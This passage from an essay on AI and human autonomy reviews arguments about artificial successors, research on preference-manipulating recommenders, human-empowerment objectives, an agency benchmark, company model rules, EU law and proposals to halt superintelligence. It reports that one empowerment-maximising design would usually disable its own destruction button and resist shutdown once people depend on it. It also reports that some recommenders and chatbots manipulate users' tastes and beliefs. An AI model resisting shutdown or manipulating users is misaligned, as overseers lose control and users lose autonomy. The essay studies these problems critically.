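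Some of his readers replied that any intelligent system would need something like boredom, because an agent that keeps doing the same thing never discovers anything better. But a gold-mining machine needs to explore only until it finds the best way to mine gold, and it can then repeat that method forever. People often want something new even when they know it won't be as good.

A better objection is that other minds could have good values of their own. Intelligent octopuses might have no families or jokes but spend their lives happily composing patterns of colour on one another's skin, and few people would call their world worthless. Yudkowsky can agree, since human sympathy extends to strange creatures who are enjoying themselves. His argument is convincing for a future that contains one endlessly repeated experience or no experience at all, but weaker for the many possible futures in which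 conscious beings live varied lives that we would find baffling. It may also prove too much, since people's values differ too. If small differences ruined everything, each of us should dread a future shaped by our neighbours' values.

### Should better minds succeed us?

If other minds could have good lives, perhaps they could have better lives than ours. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should then make way for them. He begins with the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to greatly harm future generations for a small gain to ourselves, for example by overheating the planet. This is wrong even if our choices also affect which people will be born. Shiller sees no good reason to accept this but deny that we should greatly benefit future generations when the sacrifice to us is small. Artificial beings could be wiser, kinder and healthier than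 humans, and might need far fewer resources, so on his argument the decent thing would be to let them replace us.

He doesn't want anyone to die for this or be forced to remain childless. People could choose to have fewer children. If each generation were half the size of the last, the population would fall from eight billion to zero in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, and the last people would have their artificial successors for company.

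Shiller anticipates the objection that imperfection makes human lives better. If it does, he says, designers could give artificial beings gambling problems or bad luck in love, in whatever amounts would benefit them most. It would be surprising if humans already had the ideal mixture. This argument resembles the reversal test, and it is a good answer to anyone who sees imperfections as ingredients of a good life. But the designers would have to know all the ingredients. Shiller assumes they could fairly easily leave out human vices and keep what is good in people. If Yudkowsky is right about boredom, they might remove jealousy and find out too late that they had also removed what makes loving someone different from liking them as one likes everyone else.

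Other people consider succession both good and inevitable. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) concludes that we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he expects succession because nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. Even if all of this is true, it shows only that succession will happen, and something can be inevitable, as earthquakes are, without being a reason for pride.

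Danaher takes a milder view in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He thinks that making such beings could add meaning to human lives, partly because lives like ours would continue after we die. Humans could be proud of these beings, as parents are of their children, without thinking that humans should give way to them.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known reply to arguments like Shiller's in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006. He thought that humans matter especially to us, and that we don't need to believe they also matter especially to the universe, which has no point of view. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who study humanity and conclude that this part of the universe will never be much good until we are gone. For Williams, the only question left to ask humans who agreed with them would be "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit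 Earth* (2011), a discussion of experiments on animals, quotes this question for the easier case in which the aliens are malevolent. According to the article, a truly moral civilisation would leave other moral beings alone. Shiller's gentle successors might also do so if we didn't invite them to replace us.

An obvious objection is that a racist could also ask which side we are on. Williams answers that racists seldom treat race as a sufficient reason in itself and usually invent claims about intelligence or character, whereas people openly help a stranger because she is a human being. But some racists do appeal openly to racial loyalty. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against similar objections from Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. A set of lecture notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, makes another good objection, that people can reject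 human privilege without pretending to speak for the universe. Shiller, for instance, is a human being who cares about welfare wherever it occurs.

Loyalty also seems to require less in Shiller's case than in Williams's. Williams's aliens plan to get rid of living people, so siding with them would be a betrayal. But a couple who decide not to have children betray nobody, even if every other couple decides the same.

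Cohen's argument fits this case better, because it applies even if no one is harmed. Humanity already exists and is valuable, and we can have reason to keep it even if its successors would be better. Someone who believes in maximising value might accept part of this. Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that they can explain many of Cohen's examples by saying that a thing's history gives it worth of its own. No successor could have humanity's history, just as no new cello could be the first one that Ruth made.

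Shiller thinks a few small human communities would be enough to preserve whatever is valuable about the species. But people love particular languages, towns and families as well as the species, and a few villages could not keep all of those going. Cohen's bias still has limits, and he doesn't say how much better a replacement would have to be to outweigh it. If the successors' lives were a thousand times better than ours, it would be hard to insist on keeping the planet for ourselves, though much easier to insist on sharing it.

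The two sides need different assumptions about AI consciousness. Shiller has to assume that artificial beings can be conscious, though he says it is reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether they are. Sutton has to assume something similar, unless he would be proud of successors who felt nothing. Williams and Cohen don't need to take a position, because they could give the same answers even if the successors felt more than we do.

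They also disagree about impartial value. Shiller has to assume that a good life counts equally whoever lives it, and that we have strong reason to bring about the better lives. Williams denies that there is any standpoint outside human concerns from which humanity could turn out not to matter. Cohen can accept that the successors' lives would be worth more, as long as he denies that we must always choose what is worth more.

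Even people who share Shiller's values have a reason not to hurry. Suppose that, for the same resources, an artificial being's life would be worth five human lives if the being were conscious and nothing if it were not. Replacing humans would then look like a good bet if the chance of consciousness were above 20%. But if the artificial beings turned out not to be conscious, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. The earth should remain habitable for something like a billion years, so taking another thousand years to find out whether such beings are conscious would use only about a millionth of the time available.

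## What could protect people's autonomy and values?

Humanity can take its time deciding whether to let artificial successors replace it, but waiting helps only if people can still decide for themselves afterwards. Some researchers want to protect that ability by choosing which goals they train AI systems to pursue. AI companies have published rules for their models, and the European Union has banned some kinds of manipulation. Other people think the only safe course is to build a superintelligence that does very little, or not to build one.

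### Taking away the reward for changing people

A recommender trained for long-run engagement is rewarded when its users' tastes become easier to satisfy, so one remedy is to penalize it for that. Carroll and colleagues tried this in 2022. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose to predict how tastes would develop under an unreleased recommender. Then they gave every recommendation three scores, for how well it suited the user's current taste, the user's initial taste, and the taste the user would have developed from a random feed, which stood in for natural development. An app that turned an essay reader into a clip watcher would do well on the first score and badly on the others.

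With simulated users, a recommender trained only for engagement scored 7.49 by their current tastes, −0.08 by their original tastes and −1.09 by their natural tastes, meaning those they would have developed with a random feed. When all three scores counted equally in training, the results were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The second recommender stayed much closer to what users had originally wanted, but engagement fell by about 30%, a large loss for a company that sells advertising. The researchers had also designed the simulated users so that manipulation would raise engagement, and real users may behave differently. This training also penalizes good changes in taste. For example, it would discourage a music app from teaching a girl to love string quartets if a random feed would never have done so.

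Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't penalise influence. They just give the system no credit for results that it reaches by changing the person. In their example, a robot wants to get to an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a man is standing on the path. An ordinary learner pushes him into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and his co-authors have the robot score each plan as if the man would stay on the path whatever it did. Pushing him then gains nothing, so it goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, the robot notices and takes the short way. (It doesn't fish him out, because nobody gave it points for that.)

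In an app that recommends clips, the user's preferences can take the place of the man on the path. The app scores its choices as if they had no effect on how the user's tastes develop, so making him fonder of clips doesn't raise the score. It may still make him fonder of them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a toy news service built by Krueger and his co-authors, where users become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' interests but didn't stop it, and the predictions were not noticeably worse. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift.

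So the method is safe only where unintended influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and his co-authors think political beliefs may be fairly robust to such influence, since people already withstand pressure from many sides. But if the articles that most interest a man would also radicalise him, a recommender can radicalise him even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. The designers also have to estimate how his tastes would have developed without its influence. They can't measure this by experiment beyond a single step, so they have to rely on simulations and assumptions.

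Both methods protect people's control over their own minds, but only if whoever trains the system wants to protect it. The owner of Ruth's AI companion wanted her to change her convictions and would not have used either method. Both methods are also poorly suited to some tasks. A patient who uses a therapy chatbot to become less fearful wants it to change her, and training that doesn't reward the system for changing her would give it no incentive to do so.

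### Does doing what people intend use up their agency?

Mitelut and his co-authors think that better information about what people want won't solve the problem. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, they argue that AI systems that do what people intend will still gradually remove people's power to control their world, even if the systems tell the truth and don't seek power. People's surroundings, which now include the AI, partly shape what they intend. People can also keep feeling in control after they have lost control.

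They illustrate this with a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run but whose values drift at random. An AI adviser recommends the best option and slightly raises its value, with a two-hundredth of the force of the random drift. By the end of 10,000 rounds, the person chooses one option almost every time. The results are similar when the adviser's knowledge is fixed at the person's original values. The authors call these simulations relatively trivial, and the person ends up with much more reward than he would have had without the adviser. The outcome may be harmless, as when someone settles on a café he likes. It is more worrying if the options are careers or political parties and the same adviser serves everyone.

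A commenter on their summary objected that wanting to have several good options, and to choose between them by one's own reasoning, is itself a typical human value. The commenter argued that an AI system that learned people's values properly would learn this one too, so agency needs no separate treatment. One of the authors replied that a system which weighs agency against other values will keep giving up some of it for other things, and that human values are flexible enough to let this continue. The commenter is right about a system that understands how much people value choosing for themselves. The author's reply is stronger for a system that keeps updating its model of people's values while it changes them, because each small loss of agency can make the next one seem acceptable.

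One proposed remedy is to have AI systems calculate their effect on human agency separately from any other benefit. The proposal would also remove most live human feedback from judgments of safety, because a superintelligence could deceive the people giving it. The AI systems would then judge for themselves whether they were preserving people's agency. People might keep many options, but they would lose the power to say that the systems had judged wrongly.

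### Rewarding AI for people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, have written out an objective for preserving people's power. Their robot never tries to guess what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, where a goal is any condition of the world she might wish to bring about, and estimates how likely she would be to achieve each one if she tried. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for what she expects other people to do. If $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ from situation $s$, then

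$$X_h(s)=\sum_g V_h(s,g)^2$$

is roughly the number of goals within her reach, and $\log_2 X_h(s)$ is her power in bits. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment, the robot's reward at each moment is

$$U(s)=-\Big(\sum_h \frac{1}{X_h(s)}\Big)^{1.1},$$

and it tries to keep this high over time, counting each later step 1% less than the one before. They have it favour better actions without always taking the very best, in case the formula has missed something important about power.

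Suppose Ruth can either stay in her town or leave, and each choice is certain to work. Then $X = 1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, which is one bit of power. Now suppose she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes. She can reach any of four goals, but each with a probability of only one half, so $X = 4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, which is zero bits. The robot therefore has a reason to make the world more reliable for her.

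The sum over people discourages the robot from taking power from the weak. If Ruth and a neighbour each have two sure options, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot leaves Ruth with one option and gives the neighbour a million, the sum rises to just over 1 and the reward falls. But this protection fails in a larger group. If Ruth and two neighbours each start with two options, the sum is 1.5. If the robot then leaves Ruth with one option and gives each neighbour a million, the sum falls to about 1 and the reward rises.

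Heitzig and Potham (2026) show in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* how to strengthen the protection by raising each $X$ to a larger exponent, $\xi$. A person's loss of her last choice between two options then can't be outweighed by the gains of up to $2^\xi - 1$ others who start with as much power as she has. Protecting one person from the gains of eight billion would require a $\xi$ of about 33, and the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except those with the fewest options.

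In a small simulated world, the robot in the 2025 paper learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside to let a human through. It did this in all five training runs without knowing where the human wanted to go. The 2026 paper also calculates when the robot should ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, acting at once gives her goal a score of about 0.89, where 1 means achieving it immediately and with certainty. Asking for confirmation once raises the score to about 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because it adds delay and a chance of error while confirming.

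This objective deals mainly with people's influence. It also gives the robot no reason to change Ruth's wants to ones that are easier to satisfy, since her actual wants don't appear in the formula. But the robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another if these helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this would be undesirable, though by most accounts it would be manipulation.

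The robot would also usually disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. It would normally leave a pause button working, unless people seemed too likely to press either button or relied on the robot too heavily. It would therefore be hardest to switch off once people had come to depend on it, which is when Sparrow would most want them to be able to switch it off.

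The objective wouldn't do much about overshadowing either. If Ruth's goal is for a fine cello to exist, a robot that makes one whenever she asks has given her more power. Her goal could instead be to make the cello herself, but then the robot's skill adds nothing to her power, and no formula can make a musician need the one she makes.

Objectives for a single system also leave out how systems interact. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three AI services booking restaurant tables on a Friday evening. Each makes phantom bookings to secure seats for its own users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system does its job, but hundreds of people can't eat even though there are empty tables. Gradual disempowerment could happen in the same way, even if each AI protects its own user's options.

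### Testing models for support of human agency

Companies already train assistants to respect users' judgment, so researchers can check how well the assistants do it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour they thought would help people shape their own futures. One language model wrote 500 messages for each behaviour, and another graded the replies by taking points off for specific faults.

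| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information that a good answer needs | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Has an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph full of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
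| Encourage learning | Asks for help in working out an answer without being given it | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

When asked to make a life decision for a user, a typical model expressed hesitation but recommended something anyway. Anthropic's models did best at leaving such decisions to the user, scoring 59.5%, and xAI's did worst, scoring 17.8%. But Anthropic's models did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1%. The value manipulation test is the most debatable of the six. If someone were about to turn down a well-paid commission because the fee wasn't a palindrome, a friend might ask whether they were sure, and few people would call that manipulative. The researchers chose odd values so that the models' safety training on politics or religion wouldn't interfere, so the test can't show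 how models treat the values people care most about.

More capable models did not reliably support agency better. The newest ones scored 62% to 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models had scored below 10%. But on social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% and Claude 4 models between 12% and 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that companies may have incentives to stop building models that refuse close relationships. Sharma and his co-authors found that users approved of disempowering conversations, which would be one such incentive.

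The newest models tested date from 2025, so the scores don't show how today's models behave. Each test was a single message, but dependence develops over many conversations. Human graders disagreed with one another more than the grading model disagreed with their average. Sturgeon and his co-authors warn developers not to train for high scores. A model that asked a clarifying question every time, for example, would do well on one part of the test but would soon frustrate users.

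### Rules that companies write for their own models

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. During training, the company has Claude criticise and revise its own answers using such principles, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because judgment can adapt to new situations, though relying on judgment makes Claude less predictable.

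Under the constitution, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. It should encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, since it talks to so many people. Dependence is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. Claude should suspect that something is wrong if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

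These rules are sensible for ordinary conversations, but they rely on tests that a superintelligence could pass too easily. Ruth's truthful adviser could disclose exactly what it was doing and still determine whether she kept her faith. And a system that people consult about everything will influence what they endorse on reflection.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets rules for its models. The October 2025 version tells them not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. It also forbids flattery and tells models to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The rule on isolation and reliance addresses dependence more directly than a general rule against manipulation, since someone can come to rely on even an honest chatbot for all their companionship.

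Both companies decide what their rules mean and can rewrite them. Anthropic's first priority for Claude is that it not undermine appropriate human oversight. This helps people keep their influence, but Anthropic itself does most of the overseeing. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that Anthropic's instructions take precedence over those of the businesses that use Claude, and that the businesses' instructions take precedence over users'. Critics in Lawfare complain that calling the document a constitution borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product, and that it leaves the consequences for users vague. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany asks how Claude's loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to a user comparing it with a competitor's model. The user could not easily find out. By Pettit's standard,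 she depends on Anthropic's goodwill even if its rules are good.

There is little independent evidence that models follow these rules. Sharma and his co-authors found Claude confirming delusions and scripting love messages, but those conversations took place a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show whether it has helped. In the later trial by Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the only model that hardly ever pushed a company's goal on customers, but the trial didn't test whether the Model Spec was the reason. Rules also don't protect people from companies that never adopt them, and small open-source models can be trained to persuade nearly as well as some commercial ones.

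### The European ban on manipulation

Laws can bind companies that don't want to be bound. The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers a system only if it meets all of the following conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
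3. They therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It might apply to the airline passenger in Jiang's experiment, since the chatbot used her shortage of money against her, but a court would have to decide whether losing 270 dollars is significant harm. Ordinary loneliness isn't clearly one of the vulnerabilities covered, so Ruth would probably have to rely on the first ban.

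She might fail there too. Her companion plainly changed her behaviour, and the Act doesn't require that anyone intended to harm her. But its preamble refers to serious effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and Ruth is healthy, solvent and likes her new convictions. The law treats impaired judgment as a way of causing harm, whereas for Ruth it is most of the harm. Lawmakers have a reason for this, because banning every influence that impairs judgment would mean banning much of advertising and probably some election campaigns.

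It is also uncertain how the word "purposefully" applies to a chatbot that learned from users' ratings to find and encourage the most vulnerable users, though nobody told it to. The ban covers harmful effects as well as aims, but a court may still have to decide whose purpose counts.

Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Those penalties have applied since August 2025, but no authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation yet. Several member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Cases would also be difficult to prove, because investigators would need to show what a person would have decided without the system. The bans may have led companies to drop some products, but nobody would see that effect. The bans also don't cover a superintelligence that takes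 over people's work honestly, or one that could overrule people but never does.

### A superintelligence that mostly stays out of the way

A superintelligence might best protect people's autonomy by doing very little. Yudkowsky's "Free to Optimize" (2009) suggests that improving the rules of the world may be better than having a powerful being manage people's lives. People can learn stable rules and make their own plans within them, as they do with the laws of physics. If something intervened whenever a plan was about to fail, their successes would no longer be their own. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a "gatekeeper" that would do even less, interfering only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence.

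This is one of the few proposals that address overshadowing. A gatekeeper wouldn't build cellos, so musicians would still need Ruth's. It wouldn't advise anyone about religion or run the economy, so people would keep more of their influence and more control over their own minds.

The main drawback of a rule limiting what a superintelligence does for people is the help it would prevent. If a child in Ruth's town had leukaemia and the superintelligence could cure her in an afternoon, it would be hard to defend a rule that forbade it. If the town allowed an exception for medicine, someone would ask for one for famine, and then for dangerous jobs. Eventually a young musician who couldn't afford one of Ruth's cellos would ask for a free one. He would have a point, because refusing him to keep Ruth useful would interfere with his life for the sake of hers.

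A gatekeeper would also need to watch every large computer in the world, and perhaps many small ones, to prevent rivals. It could still overrule anyone, so Sparrow would say it dominated people as much as a superintelligence that intervened more often. People who care about actual interference would much prefer the gatekeeper.

### Not building one

Sparrow concludes that people should not try to build a superintelligence, even a friendly one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Wozniak, although Wozniak had earlier expected people to enjoy life as AI's pets. The statement lists losses of freedom, dignity and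 control among the dangers, as well as extinction.

The signatories' conditions would not satisfy Sparrow. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe and the public welcomed it, it could still be people's master. The word "controllably" comes closer to meeting his objection, if it means people could reliably stop the machine for as long as it existed.

A halt would prevent all four losses to the extent that they depended on superintelligence, but weaker systems could still cause some of them. Chatbots already influence opinions, and companies could replace many workers with systems not much better than today's. To enforce a halt, governments would have to monitor the supply of advanced chips, inspect data centres and find a way to deal with any state that didn't stop. People who fear domination by a machine might reasonably worry about giving governments these powers, although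 citizens can vote a government out.

Supporters of building superintelligence measure the harm of a halt in lives lost. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent every one of those deaths from its first day, a ten-year halt would result in 600 million preventable deaths. That is 7.5% of the eight billion people alive, so on this count the halt would be worth it only if it reduced the risk of everyone dying by at least 7.5 percentage points. The assumption is extremely generous to superintelligence, which would need years to test and deliver cures and couldn't prevent every accident. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct but would only wait longer for better medicine if there were a halt.

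It also leaves out freedom, influence and the point of what people do, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against years of life. A woman with an untreatable cancer might gladly accept a friendly master if it could cure her, and it would be harsh to tell her that she was wrong. Her healthy neighbours have more time to consider what they would be giving up. They can halt AI development and resume it later, though too late for her, but they may not be able to reverse a decision to build a superintelligence that nobody can stop.
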